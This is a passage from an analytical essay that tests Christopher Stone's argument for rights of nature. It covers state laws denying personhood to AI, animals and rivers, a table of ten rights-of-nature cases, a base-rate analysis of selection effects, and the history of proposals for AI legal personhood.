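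Liebman attributes the votes to a conservative outlook that resists widening the circle of those who count. The votes did split largely by party, with only five Republicans against the two bills and only three Democrats for them. But his explanation is incomplete, because American conservatives have also campaigned to widen the circle to include foetuses. Since the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, legislators have proposed 36 bills to make foetuses legal persons, and at least six have passed. Brooks advertises his own record of "protecting the unborn". His bill is better explained by a belief that personhood belongs to human beings, including unborn ones, with corporations as an exception that the bill's supporters seldom thought about.

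### How much the statutes forbid

Liebman argues that the two laws make little sense on either of the main theories of legal personhood. On Gray's definition, anything with legal rights is a person. Utah already requires people to give some animals food, water, care and shelter, and it lets a pet benefit from a trust. If these protections give animals rights, animals were already persons of a limited kind, and Utah's personhood statute denies this without repealing the protections.

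Under Kurki's checklist, the statutes have a different problem. They do not specify which incidents of personhood they prohibit, such as owning property or being able to sue. A judge could not tell from the statutes whether a conscious robot might have a right to electricity but not to property, or whether a city could tax an AI system. Liebman calls the laws "hopelessly vague" on this reading.

Idaho put its statute in the chapter of its code on who may be a party to a lawsuit, which suggests that it is mainly meant to stop a river or an elephant from suing. The harder questions concern rights that fall short of personhood. Both Kennedy and Brooks said that the Utah legislature could still give a lake rights. Kennedy suggested a right for the Great Salt Lake to "be functional", as long as nobody called the lake a person. A lake with such a right and somebody to enforce it would have much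 of what Stone wanted. Utah's statute binds the legislature too, but a later legislature can amend it.

The Nonhuman Rights Project, which brought the case for the Bronx elephant, challenged Utah's law in January 2025, arguing among other things that it violated the separation of powers. A trial court dismissed the suit that May because it found the dispute unsuitable for a court to decide, so no court has ruled on whether the ban is constitutional.

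### Definitions in North Dakota and Tennessee

North Dakota did not pass a ban, though journalists often count it as the second state with one. The original bill, in 2023, would have denied personhood and "any right personhood entails" to AI, animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects, and also to corporations and governmental entities. Legislators removed the prohibition and passed a general definition of "person" for interpreting the state's laws. Liebman does not report their reasons, but one is obvious from the original text, since companies and public bodies could hardly own property or make contracts without any of the rights of persons. Nichols had avoided this problem in Idaho by exempting both.

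Tennessee also used a definition, in a law that covers only AI. According to FastDemocracy's legislative tracking page, *HB 849*, the word "person" in the state's code does not include AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware or any type of machine. The House approved the bill by 93 votes to 2 and the Senate by 26 to 6, and the companion bill became law in April 2026. The law is weaker than Utah's ban because it governs how judges read existing statutes and does not forbid anyone to grant AI personhood in future. But nobody can now argue that an AI system counts as a "person" under a Tennessee statute written with companies in mind.

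Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) gives the sponsors' reasons for denying personhood to AI: attempts to run AI systems for public office, companies that had appointed robots as chief executives, and suicides among people attached to chatbots. The sponsors did not mention rivers. Senator Mark Pody wanted to separate machines from "God-created life". The sponsors explained that companies could still be persons but machines could not. This definition does little about most of their examples, because a chatbot that encourages a teenager to harm himself is just as dangerous whether or not it is a person.

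### Bills in other states

Bills in other states have copied Utah's longer list. Those in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri use the same eleven categories and definitions, according to *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), an essay in The Regulatory Review by Tony Rost, who directs an organisation called The Harder Problem. In November 2024, voters in Everett, Washington, gave the Snohomish River legal rights. Three months later Hunter Abell, a state representative, introduced Washington's bill to outlaw legal status for nonhuman things, and blamed "a radical, anti-development agenda". His bill seems to include AI because it was on the list he copied, not because anyone was seeking rights for it.

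The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in 2025, covers only AI. It would declare AI systems "nonsentient" and bar them from personhood. They could not own property, manage bank accounts, run companies or marry. Claggett told Fox News he was worried that an AI "spouse" might acquire a husband's or wife's legal powers, such as making medical decisions, though he did not expect robot weddings soon. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1462*, the AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act of 2025, has much the same aims. Its sponsor introduced it again for 2026 as *HB 1769*, and a colleague introduced a parallel version as *HB 1746*. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 2286*, which copies Utah's list of things denied personhood, also followed a similar bill from the year before. The repeated introductions indicate that none of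 the 2025 versions became law.

The Oklahoma House passed HB 3546, a bill by Representative Cody Maynard, by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. At the end of June, The Regulatory Review reported no vote in the Oklahoma Senate and listed bills in Ohio, Washington, South Carolina, Missouri and Tennessee as pending. Tennessee's bill had become law two months earlier, so the list is not fully reliable. Ohio's bill will lapse if it does not pass by the end of the year, when the current session ends. As of early October 2026, the confirmed laws are the prohibitions in Idaho and Utah and the definitions in North Dakota and Tennessee.

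Declaring AI nonsentient is different from denying it personhood, because a statute can settle who may sue or own property but not whether a machine has experiences. When asked how he could be sure that AI would never have experiences, Claggett answered "imago dei", the belief that human beings alone bear God's image. The Regulatory Review counters with a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 per cent chance of AI with some inner experience within a decade. It proposes that such laws expire after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that a finding by a scientific body trigger a review. Either would suit the Ohio and Missouri bills. The essay is less fair to Idaho and Utah, whose statutes don't mention consciousness. An ordinary majority can also repeal those statutes, so the essay is wrong to claim that they close the question "permanently".

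### Keeping companies liable

The most serious argument for the AI bills is that companies should not be able to blame their machines. Maynard's example was a self-driving car. Suppose one injures a cyclist who is then owed $2 million. Today she can sue the company that built the car or the one that operates it. If the car's software were a legal person with only $50,000, the companies might tell her to sue the software instead. Maynard wanted to rule this out in advance. In Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, he said AI should have no more rights than a hammer.

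Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, told Straight Arrow News in *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* that if AI programs were legal persons, the people who built them might deny responsibility for what the programs did. Companies already limit their losses by putting risky business into subsidiaries, and they could use an AI system with legal personhood in the same way. Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, explained that one legal person can own another, and that whether the owner has to pay depends partly on whether it kept the two properly separate.

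This is a good reason to be careful about giving AI legal duties, and Utah's ban addresses it because its definition of personhood covers obligations as well as rights. But no American state treats AI as a person, so companies can't use this defence now. A ban also doesn't settle who should pay. A car maker in Utah can still argue that it could not have foreseen what its software would do, and the cyclist may lose.

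Under a California law in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, The National Law Review reports. The law removes the excuse that worried Maynard without mentioning personhood. Ohio's bill would deny AI personhood and also make its human owners or developers responsible for harm. The rule on responsibility would probably matter more to injured people. Froomkin thought it was more urgent for legislators to decide whether a chatbot is a product or a service, because the liability rules for the two are very different.

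The liability argument also does not justify banning personhood for rivers. It does not feature in Liebman's account of the Idaho and Utah hearings, where the main fears were for farming, natural resources and human uniqueness.

### Refusal or early resistance

On one interpretation, these laws refute the predictive reading of Stone's argument, which holds that the next extension of rights that seems unthinkable will probably happen. Legislators in both states considered extending personhood to rivers, animals and AI, and forbade it by large majorities.

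Another interpretation is that Stone would have expected the bans. He wrote that proposals for new rights were bound to sound odd, frightening or laughable, and the hearings included examples of all three. Legislators also rarely ban something they cannot imagine happening. Brooks laughed at the idea of defining a person until he discovered that people were seriously asking courts to recognise rivers and elephants. Stone's students were in uproar at the thought of rights for nature in 1971, but by 2024 Utah's legislators took the possibility seriously enough to outlaw it.

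This fits Utah and Washington, where legislators were responding to real campaigns. It fits Idaho poorly, because nobody there was asking for nonhuman personhood and much of what Nichols imagined was untrue. A rumour can lead to a ban as easily as a movement close to winning can. Even when an idea has become thinkable, people may still reject it.

The votes so far cannot show which of these interpretations is right, because an idea that will succeed in thirty years can meet the same resistance today as one that never will. Repeal would be good evidence for the interpretation more favorable to Stone, particularly if a state that had banned personhood for nature later gave it to a lake. A legislature might also keep the ban but give the lake a guardian and a right to a minimum water level, as Kennedy's remarks would allow. That would be a partial success for Stone's idea under another name.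 The bans would count more heavily against the prediction if they spread to states that Democrats control, or survived a change of party in the states that have them. The prediction also needs a time limit, because otherwise supporters could answer every new ban by saying that repeal was still to come.

Idaho's law is only four years old, and the evidence since then differs for nature and AI. The bans that cover nature have depended on one party, so they could fall if that party lost power. In Tennessee and Oklahoma, only two members of the lower house voted against each state's AI measure, though six senators voted against Tennessee's. Some of this support may be shallow, because no AI system has a constituency like the people who want to save the Great Salt Lake. But the lack of such a constituency is also a reason to expect the bans on AI personhood to last longer.

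## The record with the failures counted

Stone built his history of expanding rights entirely from extensions that had happened. People who continue that history with the rights of nature often do the same, listing Ecuador, the Whanganui and the Mar Menor and leaving out the Ganges and Lake Erie. A fair test of his argument has to include the proposals that judges dismissed, legislatures voted down or higher authorities suspended.

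### Ten cases side by side

Stone's three criteria, in order, concern who can sue, whose injury counts and who benefits from the relief. In the table, "as written" means the text meets the criteria, whatever happened in practice. "No" in the last column means no good evidence links the case to Stone, though he may still have influenced it.

| Case | Who asked | On what ground | Stone's criteria met | Did it survive? | Is it enforced? | Was Stone a documented cause? |
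|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mineral King, US, 1972 | Justice Douglas, in a dissent | A ski resort threatened the valley | None | Never granted | No | Yes, of the dissent |
| Tamaqua, US, 2006 | Borough council | Sewage sludge, local control | All, as written | Apparently untested | Apparently untested | Yes, by CELDF's account |
| Ecuador, 2008 | Elected assembly | Pachamama, civil society pressure | All, as written | Yes | Often, but unevenly | Possibly, through CELDF |
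| Atrato, Colombia, 2016 | Constitutional Court, in a case local communities brought | Mining pollution, the communities' way of life | All, through guardians | Yes | In part | No |
| Whanganui, New Zealand, 2017 | Whanganui iwi | Treaty claims, ancestral bond | First and third, second uncertain | Yes | Yes, within narrow limits | Not for the negotiators |
| Ganges, India, 2017 | High Court judges | Hindu reverence, official neglect | First only, and weakly | Suspended after 109 days | No | No |
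| Lake Erie, US, 2019 | Toledo's voters | Toxic algae in the water supply | All, as written | Struck down in 2020 | No | Indirectly, through CELDF |
| Mar Menor, Spain, 2022 | More than 600,000 petitioners | Polluted lagoon, local attachment | All, as written | Yes, by seven votes to five | Slowly | No |
| Elephants, New York 2022 and Colorado 2025 | Nonhuman Rights Project | Confinement in zoos | None | Courts refused | No | No |
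| Reefs and watersheds, Hawaii, 2026 | Supporters of a state bill | Climate change and other damage | All, as written | Voted down | No | No |

People asked for these rights for very different reasons. Mongabay (2025) reports on a study of cases in Ecuador, India, New Zealand and the United States that found nine patterns. Concern for the environment was not always the main motive, and Indigenous peoples and local communities did not always support the rights. This makes it hard to tell a single story in which societies gradually realise that rivers deserve rights.

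The four grants that are clearly in force, in Ecuador, Colombia, New Zealand and Spain, came from a national electorate, a national parliament or a country's highest constitutional court. No higher authority could easily overrule these bodies. A city passed the Lake Erie measure and a state court issued the Ganges ruling, and higher courts stopped both. Ten well-known cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a grant's survival depends at least as much on who made it as on how strange it seems.

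Stone's influence is best documented in the cases where it achieved least. Douglas used Stone's examples in a dissent that no other justice joined. The other direct link is to Tamaqua, a borough that the Community Environmental Legal Defense Fund (CELDF) helped with its ordinance. CELDF writes that Stone's article influenced both its own work and Tamaqua's law in *20th Anniversary of 'Rights of Nature'* (Pagosa Daily Post, 2026), an essay marking the ordinance's anniversary. CELDF also assisted Ecuador's assembly and the campaign in Toledo, so Stone may have had an indirect influence there.

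The essay quotes Stone's remark that proposals for new rights are bound to sound odd, but it does not claim that the remark persuaded anybody in Tamaqua. A councillor who helped pass the ordinance tried something new because the usual remedies had failed. As she put it, "each way we turned for help to stop it, we faced dead ends."

Enforcement is uneven even where a grant survives. In Ecuador, a case brought for the Jambato toad has stopped the infrastructure project near its home in Angamarca, according to Verfassungsblog (2026). The Eco Jurisprudence Monitor's *Initiative Index* lists an Ecuadorian ruling of August 2026 that mining in the Ortega River basin violated nature's rights. It also lists the Mar Menor's appearance before a court in Cartagena in May 2026 as a victim and private prosecutor in a criminal case over farm pollution. A lagoon prosecuting its alleged polluters is close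 to what Stone had in mind in 1972, but the case began in 2023 and has no verdict yet.

Bangladesh is a discouraging example. In 2019 its Supreme Court extended legal personhood to every river in the country, on paper a larger grant than New Zealand's or Spain's. Inside Climate News' *Rights of Nature Laws Are Coming Up Against Legal Systems* describes a study of Bangladesh and the Atrato by the Stockholm Environment Institute, a research organisation. The Bangladeshi judges did not specify what rights the rivers had. They issued 17 directives against pollution and encroachment, but many were overturned on appeal, and the rivers' guardian, a government commission, has little practical authority. The rivers are still polluted, and officials have cleared people from informal settlements on the banks because the settlements count as encroachment.

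### Six countries or fifty-six

Counts of the countries that recognise nature's rights range from six to more than 40. Liebman, citing a 2023 article, gives six, along with about seven tribal nations and fifty municipalities in the United States, and notes that the enforceability of these provisions is "largely untested". CELDF's anniversary essay of September 2026 gives more than 35 countries and more than 60 American local governments and tribal nations. CELDF's page for its *State of Rights of Nature Report* (2026) gives "over 30 nations". EIN Presswire's *Panama and For Nature Sign Strategic Agreement* (2026), a press release from April, claims over 40.

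New laws cannot explain most of these differences, since the claim of over 40 countries is older than the claim of over 35. The counts use different definitions of recognition. CELDF includes countries that recognise nature's rights "in some way", which could include a country where only one town or court has done so. The press release's count includes court decisions as well as laws.

The largest figure comes from the Eco Jurisprudence Monitor, a database maintained by an international team of researchers. In spring 2026 it listed 599 initiatives in 56 countries. *Putting the rights of nature on the map* (Putzer, Lambooy and colleagues, 2022) had earlier listed 409 initiatives in 39 countries. Both are counts of initiatives, not laws, and the Monitor's map includes countries where an initiative has been proposed but not approved.

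The Eco Jurisprudence Monitor's total is so high because its *Codebook* (2026) sets broad rules for inclusion. The list covers laws against ecocide, meaning severe and widespread or lasting environmental destruction, and some Indigenous and local customs that do not involve rights. It also includes non-binding texts, such as town proclamations, declarations by campaign groups and the verdicts of citizens' tribunals. A company can be listed for giving nature a place on its board.

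Of the first twenty entries in the Monitor's index in November 2026, eleven had the status "approved", five had failed, and four were drafts or awaiting a decision. Only four of the eleven approved entries were legislation or court rulings. The others included a Welsh town council's charter, two declarations by Indigenous communities and a Norwegian company's decision to put nature on its board. An "approved" entry is therefore not necessarily enforceable. These twenty are not a random sample, so they do not show what share of the 599 entries is binding.

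Some milestones are also uncertain. Campaigners usually treat Tamaqua's 2006 ordinance as the first modern law of its kind, but Liebman points out that the Navajo Nation enacted a statute in 2002 declaring that animals and plants "have rights and freedoms to exist". CELDF avoids the problem by calling Tamaqua's ordinance the first within "western law". If the Navajo had always held this view, their statute is also a poor example of an idea that once seemed unthinkable.

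In 2019 the UN Secretary-General, quoted by Takacs, cited a description of nature's rights as "the fastest growing legal movement of the twenty-first century". The movement started from almost nothing, so it could be the fastest growing and still be small. The United States has more than 19,000 municipalities, and fifty of them is about a quarter of one per cent. That percentage is not a success rate, because most of the others have never considered the idea.

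The numbers could soon grow again without much change in the law. *At the UN, Panama Champions a Universal Declaration* (Surma, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Panama's centre-right president asked world leaders to adopt a universal declaration of nature's rights, building on his country's own laws. If the General Assembly adopted it, campaigners could claim the support of every country that voted in favour, but the declaration would be non-binding and would not enable rivers in those countries to sue.

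### Reefs, elephants and piglets

Hawaii's legislature considered a much stronger measure, the NANI Act (SB 3323), which would have made coral reefs and watersheds legal persons. According to Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles, anybody could have sued on behalf of a reef. A court could then have stopped the harmful activity and ordered restoration, monitoring and long-term care.

The bill's drafters seem to have expected the complaint that cranks would fill the courts, since they required each lawsuit to come with "a science-backed claim". They also told judges to be generous about standing, in recognition of people's *kuleana* (Hawaiian for "responsibility") towards the ecosystem. The legislature voted the bill down, even though Hawaii had Indigenous traditions to draw on and reefs that most people want to protect, and the bill met Stone's criteria more plainly than the Whanganui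 Act does.

Advocates have also sought rights for elephants. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American group that litigates for animals, asked for habeas corpus, a court order that makes a jailer justify holding a prisoner. New York's highest court refused it in 2022 for Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo, and Colorado's highest court refused it in 2025 for elephants at the Cheyenne Mountain Zoo. According to Liebman, American judges in animal cases have relied on dictionary definitions, lawmakers' intentions, and the fact that animals have never counted as persons before. Stone attacked the last of these reasons. If past exclusion justified present exclusion, no extension of rights could ever begin.

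Courts have also repeatedly told these plaintiffs to take their case to a legislature. Liebman thinks judges should stop doing so, because legislators in Idaho and Utah relied on false stories when they banned personhood for animals. His complaint about those debates is fair, but it does not show that judges should decide the question themselves, since legislators in other states might listen to better evidence.

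The Monitor records older and stranger failures. In 1990 Germany's Green Party tried to give animals legal capacity but failed because of worries about the effect on German farming. A 2019 complaint to Germany's Constitutional Court, with 20,000 male piglets named as the plaintiffs, challenged their castration without anaesthetic and failed in 2021. Petitioners asked Ecuador's copyright office to recognise the Los Cedros forest as co-author of a song. They also failed, although the same forest had already defeated a mining company. In 2026 a Pennsylvania court dismissed a habeas corpus petition for elephants at the Pittsburgh Zoo, and the case is now on appeal.

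CELDF, which has worked for nature's rights longer than almost anyone, is worried about the movement. The June press release for its *State of Rights of Nature 2026 Report* (2026) describes the movement as on "shaky ground" and facing counterattacks, bans and corruption, with victories in "a few inspiring cases". This admission deserves some trust because it comes from an advocate, but CELDF is also arguing for its own strategy of confronting governments and companies, and against activists who prefer milder texts. CELDF also writes on the report's web page that legal recognition is "not slowing down, nor fading away".

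Both statements can be true if the number of texts is rising while the average text does less. Will Falk, the CELDF lawyer who wrote the report, warns that some activists want to make their measures "toothless in return for greater public acceptance". If he is right, a rising count is poor evidence for Stone's prediction. A proposal can stop sounding unthinkable because people have become used to it, or because its supporters have removed the parts people objected to.

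### What a list of successes leaves out

Stone looked at extensions of rights that had succeeded and found that they had once seemed unthinkable. Collecting only cases with a certain outcome leads to an error called a selection effect. Predicting whether a new proposal will succeed also requires knowing how often failed proposals seemed unthinkable.

Suppose people propose 1,000 extensions of rights and 100 are eventually adopted. The base rate, the share of all comparable proposals that succeed, is then 10 per cent. Suppose also that 810 of the 900 rejected proposals, or 90 per cent, seemed unthinkable at first.

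Now take a sceptic who believes that good ideas usually sound reasonable from the start. She thinks that only 20 of the 100 adopted proposals ever seemed unthinkable. When she hears of a new proposal that strikes everybody as absurd, she puts it in a group of 830 such proposals, of which 20 succeeded:

20 ÷ (20 + 810) = 2.4 per cent

She concludes that the proposal is almost certainly hopeless. Then she reads Stone, who persuades her that every successful extension once seemed unthinkable. She raises her figure from 20 to 100 and does the sum again:

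100 ÷ (100 + 810) = 11 per cent

Stone has given her good reason to more than quadruple her estimate, to 11 per cent. She can no longer dismiss a proposal because it sounds absurd, as the defensive reading of his argument claims. But 11 per cent is barely above the 10 per cent she would have given a proposal she knew nothing about. Seeming unthinkable is therefore almost no evidence in a proposal's favour, and the predictive reading gains almost no support.

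The prediction is even weaker if, as Stone wrote, every new proposal is bound to sound absurd. The sceptic's answer is then 100 out of 1,000, which is the base rate.

Stone's history also gives the defensive reading less support if some successful extensions of rights never seemed unthinkable. Nothing suggests that rights for trusts or municipalities ever shocked anyone. If only half of the successful proposals had seemed unthinkable, the sceptic would count 50 successes among 860 unthinkable-seeming proposals, or about 6 per cent. She should still take an absurd-sounding proposal more seriously than she did before reading Stone, but its absurdity would still count slightly against it.

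The prediction would be stronger if few of the failed proposals had seemed unthinkable. Suppose that only 90 of the 900 rejected proposals had, because most failed for ordinary reasons such as cost. Then 100 out of every 190 unthinkable proposals would succeed, or 53 per cent, and an uproar in a classroom would be a promising sign. Stone offered no evidence that failures are like this, and the cases of the piglets and the forest songwriter suggest that many sound odd.

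The real base rate is unknown and can't be calculated from the Monitor's records. Among the first twenty entries in its index, four pieces of legislation or court cases had succeeded and three had failed, which looks far better than 10 per cent. But the Monitor leaves out any campaign that never produced a draft legal text, including ideas that people laughed at before anyone wrote them down. If a group submits several ballot proposals and voters finally accept one, the Monitor normally counts them all as a single successful initiative and doesn't count the earlier defeats separately.

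Other rules lower the figure. The Monitor classes a bill as failed if it has had no result after five years. It also counts a ruling as a failure if a higher court has suspended it, which would include the ruling on the Ganges. These rules are sensible for a database of legal texts, but the Monitor did not design them to measure how often people reject an idea.

### When every reaction fits

A critic could object that no response to a proposal would ever count against Stone. If people laugh at it, a supporter can say that they laughed at the earlier ones too. The supporter can then say that the pattern has repeated if the proposal becomes law, or that it is still too early if it doesn't.

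Serious opposition fits Stone's argument just as easily. In *Rights of Nature*, an article in the conservative magazine *National Review*, Smith (2026) argues that nature's rights could turn routine development into endless litigation and cost investment and jobs. He calls the result a "coming" nightmare, so he does not treat the idea as unthinkable. A supporter could take his alarm as confirmation, because Stone said that new rights would sound frightening, but could also have taken a calm article as a sign that the idea had become respectable.

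The objection does little to weaken the defensive reading, which does not forecast what will happen to any proposal. Evidence could still show that reading to be wrong. If someone collected many old proposals and found that the ones people laughed at were adopted far less often than the ones they took seriously, laughter would be a useful warning, as the sceptic in the example believed.

Stone's argument is hard to test as a prediction because he did not say what would count as success or by when. By 2022, fifty years after he made it, the prediction had failed if success meant an American federal court letting a river sue in its own right, but had succeeded if it meant at least one country making a river a legal person. A supporter who chooses the definition after seeing the results can always claim that Stone was right.

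To test the argument fairly, someone would have to choose proposals before their outcomes are known, record how people react at the time, set a deadline, and decide in advance whether a non-binding declaration counts. Hawaii's bill would be a reasonable case to start with. Its supporters could predict that the state will let somebody sue on behalf of a reef by 2036. If that year passes without such a law, they should count that as evidence against their view and not extend the deadline.

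### Whether a river belongs on the list

The worked example treated all 1,000 proposals as one class. Stone's list contains women, enslaved people, companies and ships, and he wanted to add rivers. The success of some is evidence about the others only if they are alike in the ways that matter.

Stone's best examples of judges calling an extension of rights absurd are cases where the judges denied that human beings had abilities they plainly had. The claim in the Virginia ruling of 1858 that slaves could not choose was false, and the judges could have found that out by asking them. It is less clear what comparable mistake people make about a river, since a lawyer who says today that a river cannot choose is correct.

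Kurki goes further and doubts that a river can be a legal person, because it is unclear whether anything can go well or badly for it. If he is right, legal personhood for the Whanganui and the Mar Menor is a useful arrangement that lets certain people sue over water. The word "person" misdescribes them, and they don't belong in Stone's series of new rights-holders. Stone came close to conceding this in a 1987 book that Takacs quotes, where he called a lake "utterly indifferent" to whether it is clear and full of fish or muddy and lifeless.

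Takacs replies that Stone's imagination failed him here. He cites the environmental lawyer Cormac Cullinan, who argues that we can learn a good deal about rivers' natures from how they behave: they rush over rocks in their upper reaches, meander lower down, and sometimes flood. But describing what rivers usually do does not establish what is good for them. Dammed water also behaves as water does, and Cullinan's account implies that a river that floods a village is only acting according to its nature.

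Takacs answers more practically that the communities who depend on a river know it well and can speak for both the river and themselves. This gives a guardian something to say in court, as the Whanganui Act's four values do. It also makes Kurki's suspicion more plausible, because what can go well or badly is now partly the lives of the people beside the river.

Corporations are the closest comparison to rivers on Stone's list, closer than women or enslaved people, because they have no minds of their own either. But people create companies for a purpose and can say what would serve it. There is also little evidence that anyone found corporate rights unthinkable in the way Stone meant, and less evidence of ridicule than for the other cases on his list.

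Mixing these classes can badly distort a forecast. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 proposals concerned human beings and 60 of them succeeded, while 900 concerned everything else and 40 succeeded. The overall rate is still 10 per cent, but the rate for nonhuman things is 4.4 per cent. Someone who used Stone's whole list to estimate a river's chances would put them at more than twice the nonhuman rate.

Kurki's distinction bears on whether a grant of rights makes sense, but it does not predict which proposals succeed. An elephant clearly passes his test, since a cramped enclosure is bad for it, yet American courts have so far rejected every case brought on behalf of an elephant. Several rivers have become legal persons, although he doubts that they can be. Many people who lived beside those rivers wanted the grant, and in New Zealand it settled a dispute that the government was keen to end.

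There is also better evidence for the defensive reading than Stone had. In 1971 his students were in uproar at the idea of rights for nature, and a few years later a lawyer mocked it in verse. Stone could not have picked the idea for its success, because it had not yet succeeded. It has since become law in Ecuador, New Zealand and Spain. This one case is stronger evidence than several from the nineteenth century, because it concerns a river rather than a human being and because Stone made his argument before anyone knew the outcome. It still does not show how many ideas that provoked the same uproar in other classrooms failed.

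### Did people see rivers differently afterwards?

The explanatory reading holds that people cannot see a thing's worth until it has rights. The best test would be to ask people the same questions about a river before and after it gained rights, and to do the same in a similar place where the law had not changed. No such survey seems to have been published, so the evidence is mostly what officials do and what people say in interviews.

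Viktoria Kahui, who has studied 14 prominent cases from around the world, told IFLScience that not much happened at first after Ecuador added nature's rights to its constitution, but that judges there have come to apply them more and more often. In November 2024 the country's top court extended them to coastal marine ecosystems. Stone expected judges to act this way once people spoke of a river's rights.

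However, a judge who applies article 71 more confidently in 2026 than in 2010 may simply have more rulings to cite. The constitution's wording is abstract, and Earth Law Center, an American group that promotes such laws, describes how judges had to work out its meaning over a decade of cases that began with the Vilcabamba River in 2011. Lawyers need precedents to win easily, whatever they feel about forests.

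One of the Atrato's community guardians told the Stockholm Environment Institute's researchers that officials now deal with local people on a more "equal footing". Agencies that used to make decisions from Bogotá now have to visit the region and listen. Officials' behaviour did change after the court's ruling, but they seem to have learned to take the communities more seriously, which is different from valuing the river for itself. The ruling also ordered them to work with those communities, so they may be obeying it without having changed their minds.

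Takacs makes the boldest claim, that such laws reflect and drive a change in how people see nature. He attributes the change in New Zealand to the dominant culture, not to Māori. The interviews in Whanganui support him a little, but they cannot separate the law's effect from the effect of the rest of the settlement.

Other evidence suggests that people can value a thing that has not been granted rights. In the survey cited to Utah's legislators, most Utahns at least somewhat supported a rights-based approach to protecting the Great Salt Lake, which had no rights. In Bangladesh, according to Alison Dyke, a co-author of the Stockholm study, many communities already thought of rivers in much the way the court did. The ruling gave authority over the rivers to a government commission that focused on pollution and encroachment, which took power from the communities whose outlook the law had supposedly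 adopted.

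## Whether the argument carries over to AI

Stone mentioned computers in the 1972 article. In footnote 26, attached to his proposal to give nature legal rights, he said he would discuss only natural objects other than animals. He trusted readers to see where his analysis would also clarify what rights would involve for other things, including "humanoids, computers, and so forth".

The footnote suggests that readers could ask the same practical questions about computers, such as who would sue and who would receive the damages, but it does not predict that computers will get rights. According to *The History of AI Rights Research* (Harris, 2022), Stone returned to the subject in a 1987 book, where he asked what place law and morality should make for robots and AI, but mostly discussed who should pay when a machine causes damage. Elsewhere in the book he gave AI as an example of "utterly disinterested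 entities", which have no feelings or interests except perhaps metaphorically, but he thought a guardian might still speak for them. It is hard to see what such a guardian would ask for unless people had already decided what to protect.

### How the idea reached AI

Stone's article seems to have had only a modest influence on people who write about AI rights. Harris searched 270 academic texts on the moral standing of artificial beings and found the title *Should Trees Have Standing?* in 13 of them. The same number mentioned the film *The Matrix*, while 71 mentioned the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov and 216 mentioned animals. Nobody checked the matches by hand, so the counts are rough. But most of these writers seem to have come to the subject through fiction, consciousness or animals.

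People had already imagined rights for machines by 1972, when Stone made his argument. The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's 1921 play *R.U.R.*, in which a Humanity League objects to the exploitation of robots. In 1964 the philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote that the "civil rights of robots" might become a real problem sooner than anyone expected. An idea familiar from the theatre can still sound absurd in court, but robot rights are not a clean example of an idea that nobody could conceive of until the law changed.

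The law professor Lawrence Solum gave the question its first well-known legal treatment in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992). He called the question "only theoretical" because no program then had the abilities that would justify a court in taking it seriously. One of his two thought experiments, as *From Deep Blue to Deep Learning* describes it, asked what the law might require before an AI could serve as an independent trustee, managing property for somebody else. In the other, an AI claimed constitutional rights.

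*Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against AI personhood adapted from a 2026 book, recounts Solum's unease that refusing the second claim seemed like slave owners denying rights to slaves because they were not white, a comparison he finally rejected. He expected judges and juries to be sceptical, but thought they might change their minds if people dealt every day with AI systems that seemed to have complex, human-like intentions. Many people now talk to chatbots every day, but legislators in several American states have responded by denying AI personhood, so familiarity has not yet had the effect he thought possible.

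The political scientist Gellers (2021) makes a much fuller argument from nature's rights to those of machines in *Rights for Robots*. He sees two trends converging: robots are becoming more like people, and legal systems are recognising the rights of nonhuman things such as the Whanganui and the Atrato. He doubts that lawyers can rely on inner properties such as consciousness to decide which robots qualify, because nobody agrees how to define consciousness or detect it in another being. He gives more weight to relationships between people and robots, though he would consider both. He also draws on ecocentrism, which values whole ecosystems and not just the living things in them. According to Harris, Gellers thinks ecocentrism is the only main strand of environmental ethics that might extend rights to inorganic machines.

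The emphasis on relationships has a parallel in the Whanganui settlement, which rests on the bond between a river and its people. This emphasis could support rights for a companion robot that an old man talks to every evening, but would do little for a system that sorts parcels in an empty warehouse. Gellers also overstates the trend he relies on. He lists the Ganges among the nonhumans whose rights courts have recognised, although in 2017 the Supreme Court of India had suspended the ruling that recognised the river's rights. His figure of nearly 100 American municipal ordinances includes some that were still pending. He does acknowledge that animal-rights lawsuits have had little success in the United States.

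Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, drew on legal history more generally in a 2024 essay for the *Yale Law Journal Forum*. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, quotes her observation that American law has never had a single definition of a person. She imagined an AI that convinced a court it could think and was unhappy, and asked whether the court should reply, "Too bad, you are effectively chattel". Ehrett describes retired judges as speaking positively about AI personhood, but the passages he quotes from Forrest are mostly questions. If the definition of a person has changed before, it can change again, which supports the defensive reading of Stone's argument but does not show that the change will favour AI.

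### The law in 2026

No court or legislature appears to have recognised an AI system as a legal person as of 2026. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, found that the law treated AI as an object, not a person, wherever it had ruled. When a self-driving car crashes, for example, courts consider the conduct of the driver, the manufacturer and others in the supply chain, but do not hold the car responsible.

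The European Parliament came closest to proposing a change in February 2017, when it asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. It wanted to ensure that victims could get compensation, not to protect robots. In 2018, 285 political leaders, researchers and other experts signed a letter expressing concern about the idea. Later EU proposals dropped it, so a fair count of proposals to extend personhood has to include it as a failure.

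In the United States, a company has made an argument that comes close to claiming rights for a chatbot. The parents of a teenager who killed himself after using Character.AI, a chatbot service, sued the company in 2024. Its lawyers replied that the First Amendment "protects speech, not just human speakers". Ehrett reports that the judge, Anne Conway, was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, though she did not rule that it wasn't. A victory would have protected the company from the lawsuit, but it would not have met Stone's criteria, because the chatbot would not have gained the power to sue and no court would have considered an injury to it.

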